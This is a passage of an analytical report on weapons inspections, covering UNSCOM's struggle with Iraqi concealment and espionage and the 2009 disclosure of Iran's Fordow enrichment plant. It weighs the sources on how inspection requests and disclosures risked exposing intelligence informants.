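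Iraq's declarations about its biological weapons programme fell far short of the truth. Iraq at first admitted only that ten scientists had done defensive research. UNSCOM noticed that nobody on Iraq's list ranked between the top officials and the technicians, and it eventually established that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians had taken part. It also learned from Western suppliers that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of bacterial growth medium in 1988, but Iraq could account for only 22 tons. Iraq said the other 17 tons had gone to four regional clinics, all of which had burned down in riots. But Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms of it a year. They also needed it in small packages, because it spoils soon after opening, but Iraq had bought it in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted to producing biological agents in bulk but still denied having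 put them into weapons.

That denial lasted until August, when Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan. Iraq now had to guess what he would tell the inspectors. It withdrew its declaration and admitted to a larger programme. It also took UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, to a chicken farm that supposedly belonged to Hussein Kamel, where boxes held more than half a million pages of weapons documents. According to the Iraq Survey Group, security officers had moved the boxes there to incriminate him. Inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on top, as though someone had thrown dirt over the boxes to suggest they had been there for years.

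UNSCOM came to the same view as Tucker. According to FAS, it presented evidence in 1998 that Iraq was changing its declarations to match what the inspectors were finding. Both are the inspectors' judgements of Iraq's motives, but a captured recording from the mid-1990s gives some support from the Iraqi side. *Documents Reveal Iraqis Dodging Inspectors*, a news story, reports that an official who may have been the foreign minister told Saddam that Iraq had not cleared up everything in the nuclear field and that he believed the inspectors knew some of the problems. The remark shows that Iraq's leaders discussed what the inspectors knew, but not that they changed declarations to match it.

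UNSCOM made it harder for Iraq to tailor its answers by no longer revealing everything it knew. One case concerned equipment for making missile engines. UNSCOM had learned from other sources that an officer of the Special Republican Guard, the force that protected Saddam, had hidden some of it at his villa in 1991. When UNSCOM investigated, Iraq said the equipment came from about ten truckloads that it had taken to a dry riverbed and blown up. This did not fit what UNSCOM already knew about the villa. UNSCOM then discovered that over 100 vehicles had gathered at the riverbed and left days before any destruction began.

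### Finding out the target beforehand

In the first months of inspections, UNSCOM inspectors often named their sites 24 hours ahead, so Iraq did not need to spy to learn where they were going. Iraqi officials could remove items before the inspectors arrived and return them after they left.

The choice of team leader may also have helped Iraq guess what inspectors were looking for. In September 1991 Kay led a team to a building in Baghdad where, according to a defector, Iraq was gathering the papers of its nuclear weapons programme. The inspectors found a two-week-old order there that named Kay as the leader of the coming team and told the building's security chief to remove everything sensitive. The chief had written at the bottom that he did not have enough time. Kay thought the Iraqis had guessed he was coming for the documents. If so, his name may have been one of their clues. Iraq held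 the inspectors in the car park for four days before letting them leave with the papers.

The Iraqi Intelligence Service was the main agency for watching the inspectors. The Iraq Survey Group found that the service aimed to identify spies among them and predict which sites they would visit. Its signals branch bugged hotel rooms and intercepted telephone calls. According to a raw report from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, about 100 Iraqi officers accompanied the inspectors. The journalist Barton Gellman told Frontline that men who looked like traffic policemen reported which way UNSCOM's convoys were heading, so Iraq could often work out the destination shortly before the team arrived.

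Iraq also tried to place or recruit people inside UNSCOM. When Ekeus went to Amman in August 1995 to question the defector Hussein Kamel, Kamel recognised Ekeus's interpreter as a spy he had placed in UNSCOM. Tucker's account of this incident relies on a single report in the German magazine *Der Spiegel*. Saddam's former secretary later said that Saddam had ordered the intelligence service to recruit inspectors, especially Americans, by offering them favourable business deals. A former officer of the Special Security Organization, which guarded Saddam, claimed that his service had sources on the inspection teams who revealed planned visits. The Survey Group reports both statements but does not establish how many inspectors, if any, accepted such an offer.

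Inspectors needed helicopters to reach distant sites, and Iraq insisted on 15 hours' notice so that its air defences would not fire on the aircraft. UNSCOM hid the exact destination by declaring a large block of airspace. Tucker observed that Iraq could still draw useful clues from the block, especially if it was worried about one facility inside it.

Suppose the block covers 300 buildings and one of them is a secret store. To an outsider, each building is an equally likely target. The official in charge of the store knows that the other 299 hold nothing of interest, so he can empty his own as a precaution. A large block works better when the inspected state has many secrets inside it and too little time to move them all. Even then it protects only the surprise, and not the informant, because the inspectors reveal their target when their helicopter lands.

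UNSCOM was slow to accept that its plans were leaking. Many inspectors came from armies or intelligence services, but the United Nations was used to sharing information freely. UNSCOM eventually set up secure areas in Baghdad and New York, gave inspectors radio call-signs instead of names, and limited who could see its reports. Teams also took roundabout routes to their targets.

UNSCOM also began to identify suspect sites itself, which may have mattered more to governments with sources to protect. From September 1991 it could use an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft, and it kept the film for its own analysts. By 1996 its assessment unit in New York was choosing most of the suspect sites, using photographs, suppliers' records, earlier inspections and governments' tips. Iraq could then no longer assume that a visit to an unlikely place meant a foreign government had an informant there,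 because UNSCOM might have found the place itself.

A small change of habit could also defeat Iraq's preparations. In September 1997 Diane Seaman, leading a biological inspection team, skipped the usual cup of tea with the director of a food laboratory. She went straight up the back stairs and ran into two security men leaving with briefcases full of documents.

### Looking for the informant

There is much less evidence on whether Iraq worked back from an inspected site to the person who had reported it, which is the question that matters most to an informant.

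The best document on how Iraqi officials reasoned comes from March 1997. An inspection team, UNSCOM 182, visited 17 sites that month to look for links between the Special Republican Guard and the hiding of weapons. It also went to offices of the intelligence services, and it found nothing banned. On 23 March the head of the Iraqi Intelligence Service's internal security directorate wrote to senior officials about the team's visit to their agency. The inspectors had asked what certain acronyms stood for, and he concluded from this that they wanted to connect the agency's departments to the arms industry. He ordered his colleagues to remove the relevant files before the next team came and to answer future questions only through an authorised representative.

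*Another Example of Iraqi Cooperation*, a partisan blog post on Captain's Quarters, includes a translation of the letter and concludes that Iraq still had weapons programmes in 1997. The letter is weak evidence for that, since the traces officials were told to clean up were of materials "previously used or stored", but it is better evidence of how closely the service read the inspectors' questions. The director drew a conclusion about the inspectors' purpose, but he did not order a search for anyone who might have talked.

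In another case, Iraq punished an officer for failing to hide a document, not for informing. On 18 July 1998 inspectors waited for more than an hour at the entrance to the headquarters of the Iraqi air force, then found a document inside on the use of chemical munitions in the war with Iran. The director of Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate, which dealt with the inspectors, blamed the laziness of a brigadier who should have hidden the document while they waited. He said a court sentenced the brigadier to between five and ten years in prison. According to captured Iraqi records, the minister of defence demanded an investigation into why the inspectors had found such papers. Saddam ordered a committee to clear the arms industry's files of anything similar.

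The Iraq Survey Group and the captured records show that Iraq watched inspectors, hunted for spies among them, studied their questions and punished an officer who failed to hide a paper. Tucker states that Iraq knew the targets of several surprise visits in advance, but he bases this mainly on the condition in which inspectors found the sites. The Survey Group's account of the security services describes no case in which the choice of a site led those services to an informant. This is only weak reassurance for a requesting state, because much of the Survey Group's evidence came from detained officials, who often played down their own part or blamed people who had died or fled. Few of them would have volunteered that they had hunted down an informant.

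Hussein Kamel, the most damaging source, revealed himself as a source by defecting publicly. He returned to Iraq in February 1996, supposedly with the promise of a pardon, and died days later in a shoot-out with members of his own clan.

### Why later visits found so little

The first surprise visits to undeclared sites revealed a great deal about Iraq's nuclear and missile programmes. After 1992, tips from national intelligence agencies about hidden Scud missiles, chemical weapons or nuclear material repeatedly sent inspectors to sites where they found nothing. Tucker attributes this partly to Iraqi counterintelligence. Several sites had been so carefully swept that the staff seemed to have expected the visit.

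In many cases there was probably nothing left to find. Iraq had destroyed most of its hidden weapons in the summer of 1991, and the American-led search after the invasion found no stockpiles. The Foreign Service Journal concludes that years of inspections had largely disarmed Iraq, but that nobody outside the country was convinced. Tucker could not have known this in 1996. An accurate tip from May 1991 about a missile store would have led inspectors to an empty building in 1993, even if Iraq had no warning of the inspection.

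Leaks still explain part of the pattern, because Iraq did have things to hide after 1991. Before the documents turned up at the chicken farm, Iraqi officers kept them in a series of houses in Baghdad. Engineers worked secretly on missile guidance in 1993 and 1994, and the germ weapons plant at Al Hakam stood until UNSCOM blew it up in June 1996. But the remaining hidden items were mostly papers and components, which a few trucks could move at short notice.

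The chicken farm convinced UNSCOM that Iraq had a central organisation for hiding things, and from 1996 UNSCOM searched for that organisation. The search took inspectors to the guards, barracks and offices closest to Saddam. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, pointed out that the Special Republican Guard both oversaw the concealment and protected the regime. In June 1996 Iraq declared five guard bases off limits, citing national security, and aimed anti-aircraft missiles at UNSCOM's helicopters.

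Most of Iraq's obstruction in these years is easier to explain as protecting Saddam than as protecting weapons. In a letter that the United Nations (1997) circulated, Iraq complained that the inspectors' behaviour threatened its national security and its "leading institutions". The complaint was self-serving, but it is consistent with Coe and Vaynman's view that inspections exposed how Saddam protected himself. UNSCOM was eavesdropping on the radio traffic of the units that guarded him.

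The orders these units received fit the same explanation. Two senior officers of the Special Security Organization told the Iraq Survey Group that Saddam's son Qusay wanted his men to hide certain papers when inspectors came to their offices. These included orders from Saddam, war plans, anything about Saddam's family, staff names, and financial records. Officers kept such papers at home until the inspectors had gone.

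UNSCOM saw the results of such orders without knowing their content. UNSCOM's final report on Iraqi obstruction, as summarised by the Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation of the 2003 war, described regularly finding "missing files, cleansed rooms, purged computers". Gellman describes one of the last visits to an office of the Special Security Organization. The lights went out as the inspectors drove up. They searched the building by torchlight and found men at bare desks with empty folders. The men said they registered marriages. The missing papers may have concerned weapons, but they could equally have been lists of bodyguards.

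American analysts came to assume that Iraq was hiding weapons because it acted as though it was hiding something. Saddam misread the Americans in turn. According to The Foreign Service Journal, he knew the true state of his weapons programmes and felt that the United States must know it too.

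## Choosing the moment: the disclosure of Iran's Fordow site in 2009

UNSCOM's inspectors in Iraq sometimes had only hours to act on a tip before trucks carried the evidence away. Governments that find a factory inside a mountain can choose when to reveal it, because the factory cannot be moved. The United States, Britain and France had that choice over Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant that Iran was building in tunnels near Qom. American intelligence had watched the site for about three years when the three governments announced it on 25 September 2009. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant in a vague letter four days earlier.

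An enrichment plant raises the share of the uranium isotope that splits most easily, in Iran's case by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Power reactors generally need a share of up to about 5 per cent, and bombs need about 90 per cent. Iran already had a declared plant at Natanz, but the IAEA's inspectors would have noticed any attempt to make bomb material there. American officials therefore expected Iran to build a second plant in secret, as one of them told reporters in an anonymous briefing on the day of the announcement (transcript in the American Presidency Project's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility*, 2009).

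### From suspicious tunnels to an enrichment plant

The first public hint came from an Iranian dissident group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, whose information had exposed Natanz in 2002. In December 2005 it announced that Iran was tunnelling near Qom for an underground nuclear facility. The Sunday Times recalled this in an article that the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal* (2009) reprinted the week after the 2009 disclosure.

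The CIA noticed the mountain at Fordow in 2006, when Iran moved an anti-aircraft battery there, according to TIME's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure* (2009). The battery showed that the site mattered to Iran, but not what it was for. A French security consultant told the magazine that some analysts feared it was a decoy, meant to hold Western attention while Iran worked elsewhere.

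A human source seems to have settled much of the doubt about Fordow's purpose. The Irish Times' *Executed British mole was key to eliminating any doubts that Iran pursued* (2023), a republished New York Times investigation, describes how a senior British intelligence official flew to Tel Aviv in April 2008 to tell the Israelis that Britain had a spy with access to Iran's nuclear secrets. The spy had reported that Fordow was an enrichment site. Western agencies had seen the construction in satellite images but had taken it for a military storage site.

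American officials gave different accounts of how early they understood this. One told reporters in Pittsburgh that they had information about the plant's purpose "from the very beginning". The U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, prepared for the same day, claimed high confidence only from earlier in 2009. The later date is easier to believe because it flatters the agencies less and fits reports that analysts had considered that the site might be a decoy or a military store.

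Barack Obama learned of the site after his election in late 2008. In early 2009 American agencies detected sensitive equipment going into the tunnels. In late July Obama told his staff to prepare a detailed presentation with the British and the French by the third week of September, when world leaders would gather in New York for the United Nations General Assembly.

### Why they waited

At the briefing, a reporter asked why the United States had not alerted the world years earlier, before the plant was nearly finished. An official replied that a tunnel at an early stage of construction could have many uses. The three governments had wanted to wait until nobody could deny that the site was for centrifuges.

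The intelligence failure over Iraq made American officials more cautious. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, said on television that they had delayed the disclosure partly "to ensure that our conclusions about its purpose were right" (Gilmore 2009, *Gates*). China's response suggests that the caution was justified, because its officials wanted to look at the intelligence and hear from international inspectors before taking a position.

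The second reason for the delay was coordination. Officials said they had needed time to reach a firm judgement with Britain and France, and they also wanted the disclosure to serve their diplomacy. The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany had invited Iran to talks. The Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site* quotes a Western diplomat as saying that if they had revealed the plant sooner, "we would have been accused of torpedoing the process". In a Washington Times report relayed by Fox News, a high-ranking official described the delay as a way of preparing the ground for maximum effect.

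Officials were less open about protecting their sources. They did not name it as a reason for the delay, either in briefings or in the prepared answers. They called the intelligence very sensitive and refused most questions about how they had obtained it. Source protection probably influenced the timing, but the public explanations do not show how much.

### What waiting gained and what it risked

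Waiting to disclose the site produced a case that inspectors could check. When they visited on 26 and 27 October, they found a plant at an advanced stage of construction, according to the IAEA's November report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009). Workers had installed centrifuge mounting pads, pipes, tanks and electrical cabinets. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, and its layout was consistent with the design details governments had supplied. In 2006 inspectors might have found only tunnels, which Iran could have called a bunker.

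No centrifuges had arrived when the governments disclosed the site. The plant was already recognisable, but American analysts thought it could not enrich anything before 2010. Waiting much longer would have added little to the case and given Iran a working plant.

The disclosure may also have made Russia more open to sanctions. On 23 September Obama told President Dmitry Medvedev about the site, and Medvedev said publicly that sanctions were sometimes inevitable. But the United States had dropped a plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe the week before, and many observers thought Russia had changed its tone in return.

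Waiting also carried risks. Somebody might leak the secret, Iran might reveal the plant first and present itself as cooperative, or the spy might be caught. In 2008 Iran arrested Alireza Akbari, the man later reported to be the source, and held him for four months on suspicion of spying for Britain. He did not confess, powerful friends vouched for him, and Iran closed the case. By September 2009 the three governments no longer depended on one man's word, because they also had satellite images and other sources.

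The partners weighed the risks differently. TIME reported that the Europeans wanted to expose the plant at once, while the Americans became more patient as they gathered more evidence. The White House planned to raise the site when Iran came to the talks. If Iran stayed away, Obama would reveal it in his September speech to the General Assembly.

### Iran writes first

At some point the Americans learned that Iran knew about the surveillance, which left them with less to gain from silence. By Axelrod's argument, there is more reason to use a secret when its owner is about to lose it anyway, and the Americans now risked losing the surprise. The people who had supplied the information still needed protection, however. Officials prepared their presentation for several contingencies, including a leak and an Iranian declaration.

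They had still not settled on a date when Iran's letter arrived. The order of events was as follows:

| Date in 2009 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 September | Iran writes to the IAEA that it is building a "pilot" plant to enrich uranium to no more than 5 per cent |
| 22 September | IAEA officials tell two of Obama's advisers in New York, and five advisers debate the response until the early hours |
| 23 September | Obama tells Medvedev about the site |
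| 24 September | American, British and French intelligence officers brief the IAEA in Vienna |
| 25 September | Obama, Gordon Brown and Nicolas Sarkozy announce the plant in Pittsburgh, and the IAEA asks Iran for access |
| 4 October | Iran agrees to let inspectors in |
| 26–27 October | Inspectors examine the plant |

The U.S. government's *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*, a paper from that week, dates the Vienna briefing to Wednesday, 23 September. The officials in Pittsburgh, who went through the week day by day, put it on Thursday afternoon. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, also gives Thursday as the date in his memoir.

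European officials urged Obama to accuse Iran on the Thursday morning, when he was to chair the Security Council. According to The New York Times, the White House refused because it needed time to brief the IAEA and its allies, and because Obama did not want to distract from a resolution on nuclear weapons he was about to put to the Council. The announcement came a day later.

A reporter asked whether the Americans would have kept quiet until the talks on 1 October if Iran had not written. An official called the question "a reverse hypothetical" and declined to answer. In its prepared answers, the government claimed that it had always intended to disclose the site early in any dialogue, so Iran's letter probably brought the announcement forward by a week or so. The letter also meant that the three leaders, instead of confronting Iran in private, had to explain in public why a plant that Iran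 had just declared was still a scandal.

### Why did Iran declare the plant?

According to American officials, Iran had discovered that the plant was no longer secret and confessed before others could accuse it. The letter gives this some support. It was short and had almost no detail, and Greg Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official then on the staff of the Senate intelligence committee, thought that somebody had put it together in a hurry.

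U.S. officials expressed more certainty to reporters than they did in writing. In Pittsburgh they told reporters they had learned, before Iran sent its letter to the IAEA, that Iran knew the plant had been discovered. In the U.S. government's public points they wrote only that fear of exposure "may have" prompted the timing, and their prepared answer to why Iran had revealed the plant was "We do not know."

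Newspapers also disagreed about when the Americans learned that Iran knew the site had been discovered. The New York Times said late spring, and The Washington Post said early September. If Iran had known since the spring, it waited about four months before writing to the IAEA, so discovery alone cannot explain why it chose 21 September. An early September date would leave only two or three weeks, about as long as a government might take to agree on a damaging admission. The July order to prepare for an Iranian declaration fits the earlier date better, but officials described that order to reporters only after Iran had written.

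The journalist Gareth Porter rejected the official explanation in Common Dreams (2012). He argued that Iran probably wanted to strengthen its negotiating position before the talks ten days later. He also doubted that Iran had ever believed the site was secret, since dissidents had pointed to it in 2005 and American satellites had been passing over it for years.

Porter's main evidence comes from ElBaradei's memoir. When the State Department's Robert Einhorn briefed ElBaradei on 24 September, ElBaradei was irritated and asked why he had not been told sooner. Einhorn replied that the United States "had not been sure of the nature of the facility". Porter infers that the Americans could not have been about to expose it. But Iran's decision to disclose the site depended on what Iran believed, and it may have feared exposure whether or not Washington was certain. Einhorn's reply also conflicts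 with the high confidence that officials said they had in 2009, and it may have been a polite excuse for not telling the IAEA sooner.

The argument about the dissidents is similarly limited. Iran could know that satellites were photographing its tunnels and still believe that nobody had identified the plant inside them. If the account of the British spy is right, that belief would have been correct until 2008.

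Porter's suggestion about the talks is stronger, and a detail in the IAEA's report supports it. On 22 September, the day after the Fordow letter, Iran sent the agency preliminary design information on a nuclear power station it planned to build at Darkhovin. The agency had asked for this in December 2007. In both letters Iran presented the information as a gesture of cooperation, not a legal duty. Two declarations in two days look like preparation for a negotiation. They could also be an attempt to make an embarrassing admission look routine. The two motives are compatible, since a government that knows its secret is out may well confess just before talks, when it can present the confession as goodwill.

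### Did Iran mean to deceive the agency?

Whether Iran meant to hide the plant, a separate question from why it wrote when it did, depends partly on a rule called Code 3.1. In 2003 Iran accepted a version that requires a state to supply design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. In March 2007 it announced a return to an older version, under which it had to report only six months before nuclear material arrived. Crail reported in *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed* that President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad claimed Iran had given 18 months' notice and deserved praise. The IAEA's legal adviser had already concluded that Iran could not change the rule without the agency's consent.

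Iran told the inspectors that its atomic energy organisation had received the site only in the second half of 2007, as a backup in case Natanz was bombed. That would put the decision after the rule changed. In response, the inspectors cited commercial satellite images of construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, and governments' claims that design work had begun in 2006. The images do not prove that Iran decided earlier, because Iran maintained that it had first dug the tunnels as a general shelter. The agency found that Iran had breached its obligations even if Iran's dates were correct.

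Two analysts at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) concluded in *Figuring Out Fordow* that the timing of Fordow's construction and announcement did not prove an intention to deceive, though it raised troubling questions. They calculated that the plant was far too small to fuel a power reactor and too small to be of much use for weapons by itself. They thought it might be one of several secret plants, and the only one found so far. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Fordow could produce up to twice as much bomb material as the FAS analysts had calculated, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009).

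On 29 November, two days after the IAEA's board rebuked it, Iran announced plans for ten more enrichment plants. The analysts wrote that it was becoming harder to give Iran the benefit of the doubt. The announcement fits their idea of a network, but it may also have been a show of defiance. Joshua Pollack's *Modified Limited Hangout @ Qom, MNSR* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) compared Iran's account to the partial confession that Richard Nixon's aides discussed during Watergate. Iraq had often done the same with UNSCOM, admitting roughly what it thought the inspectors already knew.

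Different evidence would answer the two questions:

| Evidence | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Iranian drafts of the letter and minutes of the decision to send it | Whether a security warning or the coming talks prompted the letter |
| Western intelligence on what Iranian security officers knew, with dates | Whether Iran knew that others had identified the plant, or only that satellites were watching the mountain |
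| Original design drawings and interviews with the project manager | Whether Iran decided to build the plant before March 2007 |
| Iranian plans for the plant's first years of operation | Whether Iran ever intended to declare it before it started work |

The IAEA asked for the drawings and the interviews in 2009. The Western intelligence would be the quickest way to test the official explanation, but it appears to still be secret, and publishing it might show Iran how the Americans learned what its security officers knew.

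### What the announcement told Iran

Much of what the Americans published in September 2009 could not be seen from a satellite. They knew that Iran planned about 3,000 centrifuges and had installed the supporting infrastructure that year. They also knew that the civilian atomic energy organisation ran the project, although the plant lay on a Revolutionary Guard base. They stated that only the organisation's most senior officials had heard of it. Iran could infer that someone had talked or that someone had read its documents.

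That last detail was especially risky for any informant, because the Americans had told Iran that they knew how few people shared the secret. A senior intelligence official added that Western agencies had "excellent access" to the site and several independent sources. The New York Times took this to suggest human spies. The mention of several sources made each of them somewhat harder to identify, as did reports that American agencies had broken into Iranian computers.

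The officials also wrote in their public points that they did not know what type of centrifuge Iran would install, though others told The New York Times that it was an old Pakistani design. If the written statement was accurate, Iran learned that this part of its plans was still secret.

Officials may have revealed the most when they explained Iran's letter. They said Iran had learned of the surveillance, which showed that they had some way of finding out what Iranian security knew. An Iranian officer who read the transcript had reason to look for a leak among the people investigating the first leak, as well as among the engineers.

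At the American Presidency Project briefing, officials refused to say in which year they had found the plant, which of the three countries had found it first, how Iran had learned that they knew, or whether there were other secret sites. They also would not describe what had finally convinced them that it was a centrifuge plant. But the next morning, The Washington Post printed an approximate date for the discovery, early 2007. In October, TIME published the year 2006 and the story of the anti-aircraft battery, and CIA director Leon Panetta told the magazine on the record that the agency had conducted covert operations in the area.

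If Akbari was the source, the announcement did not immediately expose him. He moved to London in 2010, became a British citizen, and travelled back to Iran at least three times before his arrest there in 2019. Iran hanged him in January 2023. Two Iranians with links to the Revolutionary Guard told The New York Times that Russian intelligence had helped Iran identify him as the source of the Fordow leak, The Irish Times reported. His family denies that he was a spy, and Britain has never acknowledged him. In a recording that USIP describes, he said torture had forced him to confess.

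Nobody has explained how Russia knew. In September 2009 the United States had shared technical intelligence on Fordow with Russia, China and Germany to win their support for sanctions. There is no evidence that this exposed Akbari, but each government that received the material increased the risk that a clue to its source would leak.

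## Passing intelligence to UNSCOM, and the spying controversy

The governments that announced Fordow did so in their own names, so Iran knew whose spies to look for. A state can instead pass its information to an inspectorate and let the inspectors make the request. The request then comes from the United Nations and could be based on information from any of dozens of governments or on the inspectors' own work. States tried this on a large scale with UNSCOM, but the United States, its main supplier of information, ended up using the inspections to collect intelligence for itself.

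### How UNSCOM got its information

One of Rolf Ekeus's first acts as UNSCOM's chairman was to write to many governments asking for everything they knew about Iraq's banned weapons. He recalls in Yale-UN Oral History's *Rolf Ekeus* (1998) that only the United States answered the first round. Anyone who knew this could have traced an early tip to Washington. An inspectorate can hide who supplied a tip only if it has several suppliers, and UNSCOM took years to find them. According to TIME, Richard Butler, who succeeded Ekeus in 1997, said that 40 or more other countries had contributed.

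Governments shared more intelligence once they believed UNSCOM could keep a secret. Members of the US Congress wanted UNSCOM to name the companies that had supplied Iraq's weapons programmes, but Ekeus refused. When inspectors found a foreign machine, UNSCOM told only the government of the country it came from. Inspectors signed contracts promising to report to the chairman, not to their own governments.

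Suppliers also protected themselves by sending prepared summaries instead of raw data, and Ekeus thought that many had slanted the material to point inspectors in a certain direction. Summaries hid the source but also made it harder for inspectors to judge how good the source was. UNSCOM could partly make up for this because its analysts had so much other information to compare each fragment with. A name that a defector mentioned in passing might mean nothing to the government that supplied it but be decisive for UNSCOM.

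UNSCOM called its analysts in New York the Information Assessment Unit. Its spokesman explains in Yale-UN Oral History's *Ewen Buchanan* (2001) that the commission avoided the word "intelligence" because it suggests something illegitimate. But Jacobs (1999), a former chief inspector, argued in *UNSCOM* that disarming a country against its will had made the commission an intelligence agency, and that Iraq treated it as one.

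To find suspect sites without a tip, the unit's analysts searched aerial photographs for double fences, watchtowers, heavy traffic and new ventilation on factory roofs. They also looked for buildings with the same outline as a known weapons plant, since Iraq sometimes built a second copy in secret. Ekeus estimated that about 90 per cent of the places UNSCOM's helicopters then examined more closely were innocent. These false alarms helped conceal real tips, much as the random visits did in the 500-site example.

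Many of the photographs came from the U-2 aircraft, which UNSCOM leased from the United States with an American pilot. In Yale-UN Oral History's *Rolf Ekeus* (2000), the former chairman explains that the pilot was formally under UNSCOM's command, so that Iraq could not hang him as a spy if it shot him down. The aircraft flew from Saudi Arabia once or twice a week. About two days before each flight, UNSCOM told Iraq when the aircraft would arrive and leave and where it would enter Iraqi airspace, but not its route or targets. The pilot had to know the route, however, which meant the United States could learn which places interested UNSCOM. In October 1997 Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, complained that the Americans monopolised the means of intelligence. According to the Iraq Inquiry, he asked for an aircraft from a neutral state.

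The United States also provided detailed pictures from its own satellites. UNSCOM kept the plans based on all this material within a very small group. Ekeus says that only he, the mission planner and the operations officer knew where the next inspection would go, and that the team found out in Iraq. Some missions were hard to disguise even from the team. Divers training to search the Tigris, where Iraq had dumped smuggled missile guidance systems, could tell that the search would be underwater.

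### Shake the Tree

Buchanan describes the method UNSCOM developed to find Iraq's concealment organisation. Inspectors went to one site and watched whether their arrival set off activity at another, or sent trucks moving between two other sites. The movements could show who gave the orders and which units owned the trucks. Ekeus tried to time visits so that the reaction would be visible from the U-2, UNSCOM's helicopters or an American satellite.

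Iraq was bugging the inspectors, and Ekeus decided to eavesdrop in return. From early 1996, inspectors used scanners to pick up the short-range radios with which Iraqi security men coordinated Iraq's concealment efforts. TIME reports that Scott Ritter, a leading inspector, persuaded Israel's intelligence service, the Mossad, to provide the scanners. Ritter says in Yale-UN Oral History's *Scott Ritter* (1998) that he had been an intelligence officer in the US Marine Corps until shortly before he joined UNSCOM in 1991. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) reports that the United States also supplied eavesdropping equipment, and that British and Israeli analysts helped to interpret the recordings.

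The operation was code-named Shake the Tree. In The Washington Post of 6 January, Gellman (1999) described it as a way to synchronise inspections with intelligence techniques so that Washington could look and listen while Iraq moved contraband.

Shake the Tree used inspection requests to produce intelligence, whereas a request normally uses it up. Inspectors could visit a building without a tip about it, as long as the visit made people who feared for another building react. This gave informants some extra cover, since UNSCOM might have chosen a site only to see what happened elsewhere. But the method works only while the other side keeps reacting. Once Iraq understood it, Iraqi officers could leave everything where it was, stop using their radios or send out empty trucks. They could also say, with some justification, that the inspectors had come to spy.

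The recordings were of limited use during an inspection. TIME reports that 99 per cent of the conversations were useless and that the British grew tired of going through thousands of hours of them. American officials told the Washington Post (1999) that the inspectors never heard Iraqi communications in real time, though the material helped them understand how Iraq hid things.

UNSCOM also had trouble getting the results. In September 1996 Ekeus met CIA director John Deutch and gave him a memo complaining that the Americans had denied UNSCOM the data from "three special collection missions" it had undertaken since January. The memo is better evidence than most of what people said later, because Ekeus wrote it for the CIA more than two years before the public quarrel. It shows that UNSCOM knowingly helped to collect intelligence and that its chairman did not control what happened to that intelligence.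 Buchanan counts three initial inspections aimed at Iraq's concealment in 1996, which may be the same missions.

### The American takeover in 1998

According to TIME's account of the takeover, based on American intelligence and military officials, inspectors carried the scanners in backpacks. By the end of 1997, Butler and his colleagues feared for the inspectors' safety if the Iraqis searched one. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, offered an automated system. In March 1998, Defense Intelligence Agency officers entered Baghdad as members of UNSCOM and installed listening devices inside ordinary-looking objects. The devices sent recordings by satellite to NSA headquarters in Maryland, where computers searched the conversations for key words.

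Ritter gave Lynch a different account, in which the United States had not run the eavesdropping before March 1998. The Americans then pressed Britain and Israel to withdraw, "bullied their way in" and took control in April with Butler's approval. By August, when Ritter resigned, they had not once briefed UNSCOM on what they had heard. Vest and Madsen (1999) also quote him as saying that only foreign staff with American security clearances were allowed to operate the equipment, so the United States controlled the system while people of other nationalities operated it.

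Butler called the charge that he had handed such a function to the Americans "completely false". American officials said they had given him and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*.

Some of these accounts are compatible. The Americans may have both worried about inspectors carrying scanners in their backpacks and wanted sole control of the recordings. Butler and Duelfer may have received extracts that they did not pass on to Ritter. But Ritter and the officials both say that an American agency now heard everything first and decided what UNSCOM would see. Before 1998, UNSCOM could at least turn to British and Israeli analysts.

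### Antennas in the camera relays

On 2 March 1999 The Washington Post revealed a separate operation. UNSCOM had cameras at weapons plants and research centres across Iraq, as part of a monitoring system that grew to cover more than 300 sites. At first the cameras recorded onto tapes, which inspectors drove out to collect. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999) reported that the American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives. He reported that they had concealed antennas in the relays that could intercept microwave transmissions, and had put some relays near important junctions of the Iraqi army's communications.

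Microwave links run in a narrow beam from hilltop to hilltop, so aircraft and satellites can rarely intercept them. The relays gave the Americans a position on the ground and a reason to visit it. The system's designer, an American military intelligence operative, made repeated "maintenance" visits between September 1995 and June 1996. He told UNSCOM so little about his work that he clashed with its director of operations, himself an American air force colonel.

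According to a US official, American agencies already had Shake the Tree but kept a second channel because they did not want their access to Iraqi military communications to depend on "a multinational body that might or might not continue to operate". They therefore did not tell Ekeus or Butler about the second channel. Gellman's sources said the CIA did tell Duelfer, so that UNSCOM's headquarters would not get in the way. *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (Yale-UN Oral History, 2000) records that Duelfer was on secondment from the State Department.

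| | Portable scanners, 1996–98 | Automated devices, from March 1998 | Antennas in the relays, from 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Iraq's security services | Iraq's security services | The Iraqi army |
| Who ran it | UNSCOM, with British, Israeli and American help | The United States, according to Ritter and American officials | The United States |
| Did UNSCOM's chairman know? | Yes | Yes, but Butler denies giving up control | No, according to Gellman's sources |
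| What UNSCOM received | Some of the results, late | Disputed | Nothing |

Ekeus doubted the story about the antennas. Iraqi technicians took the relay stations apart all the time, he said, and would have noticed anything that did not belong there. His objection is serious, but American agencies were practised at disguising such devices, and officials had judged the risk of discovery low.

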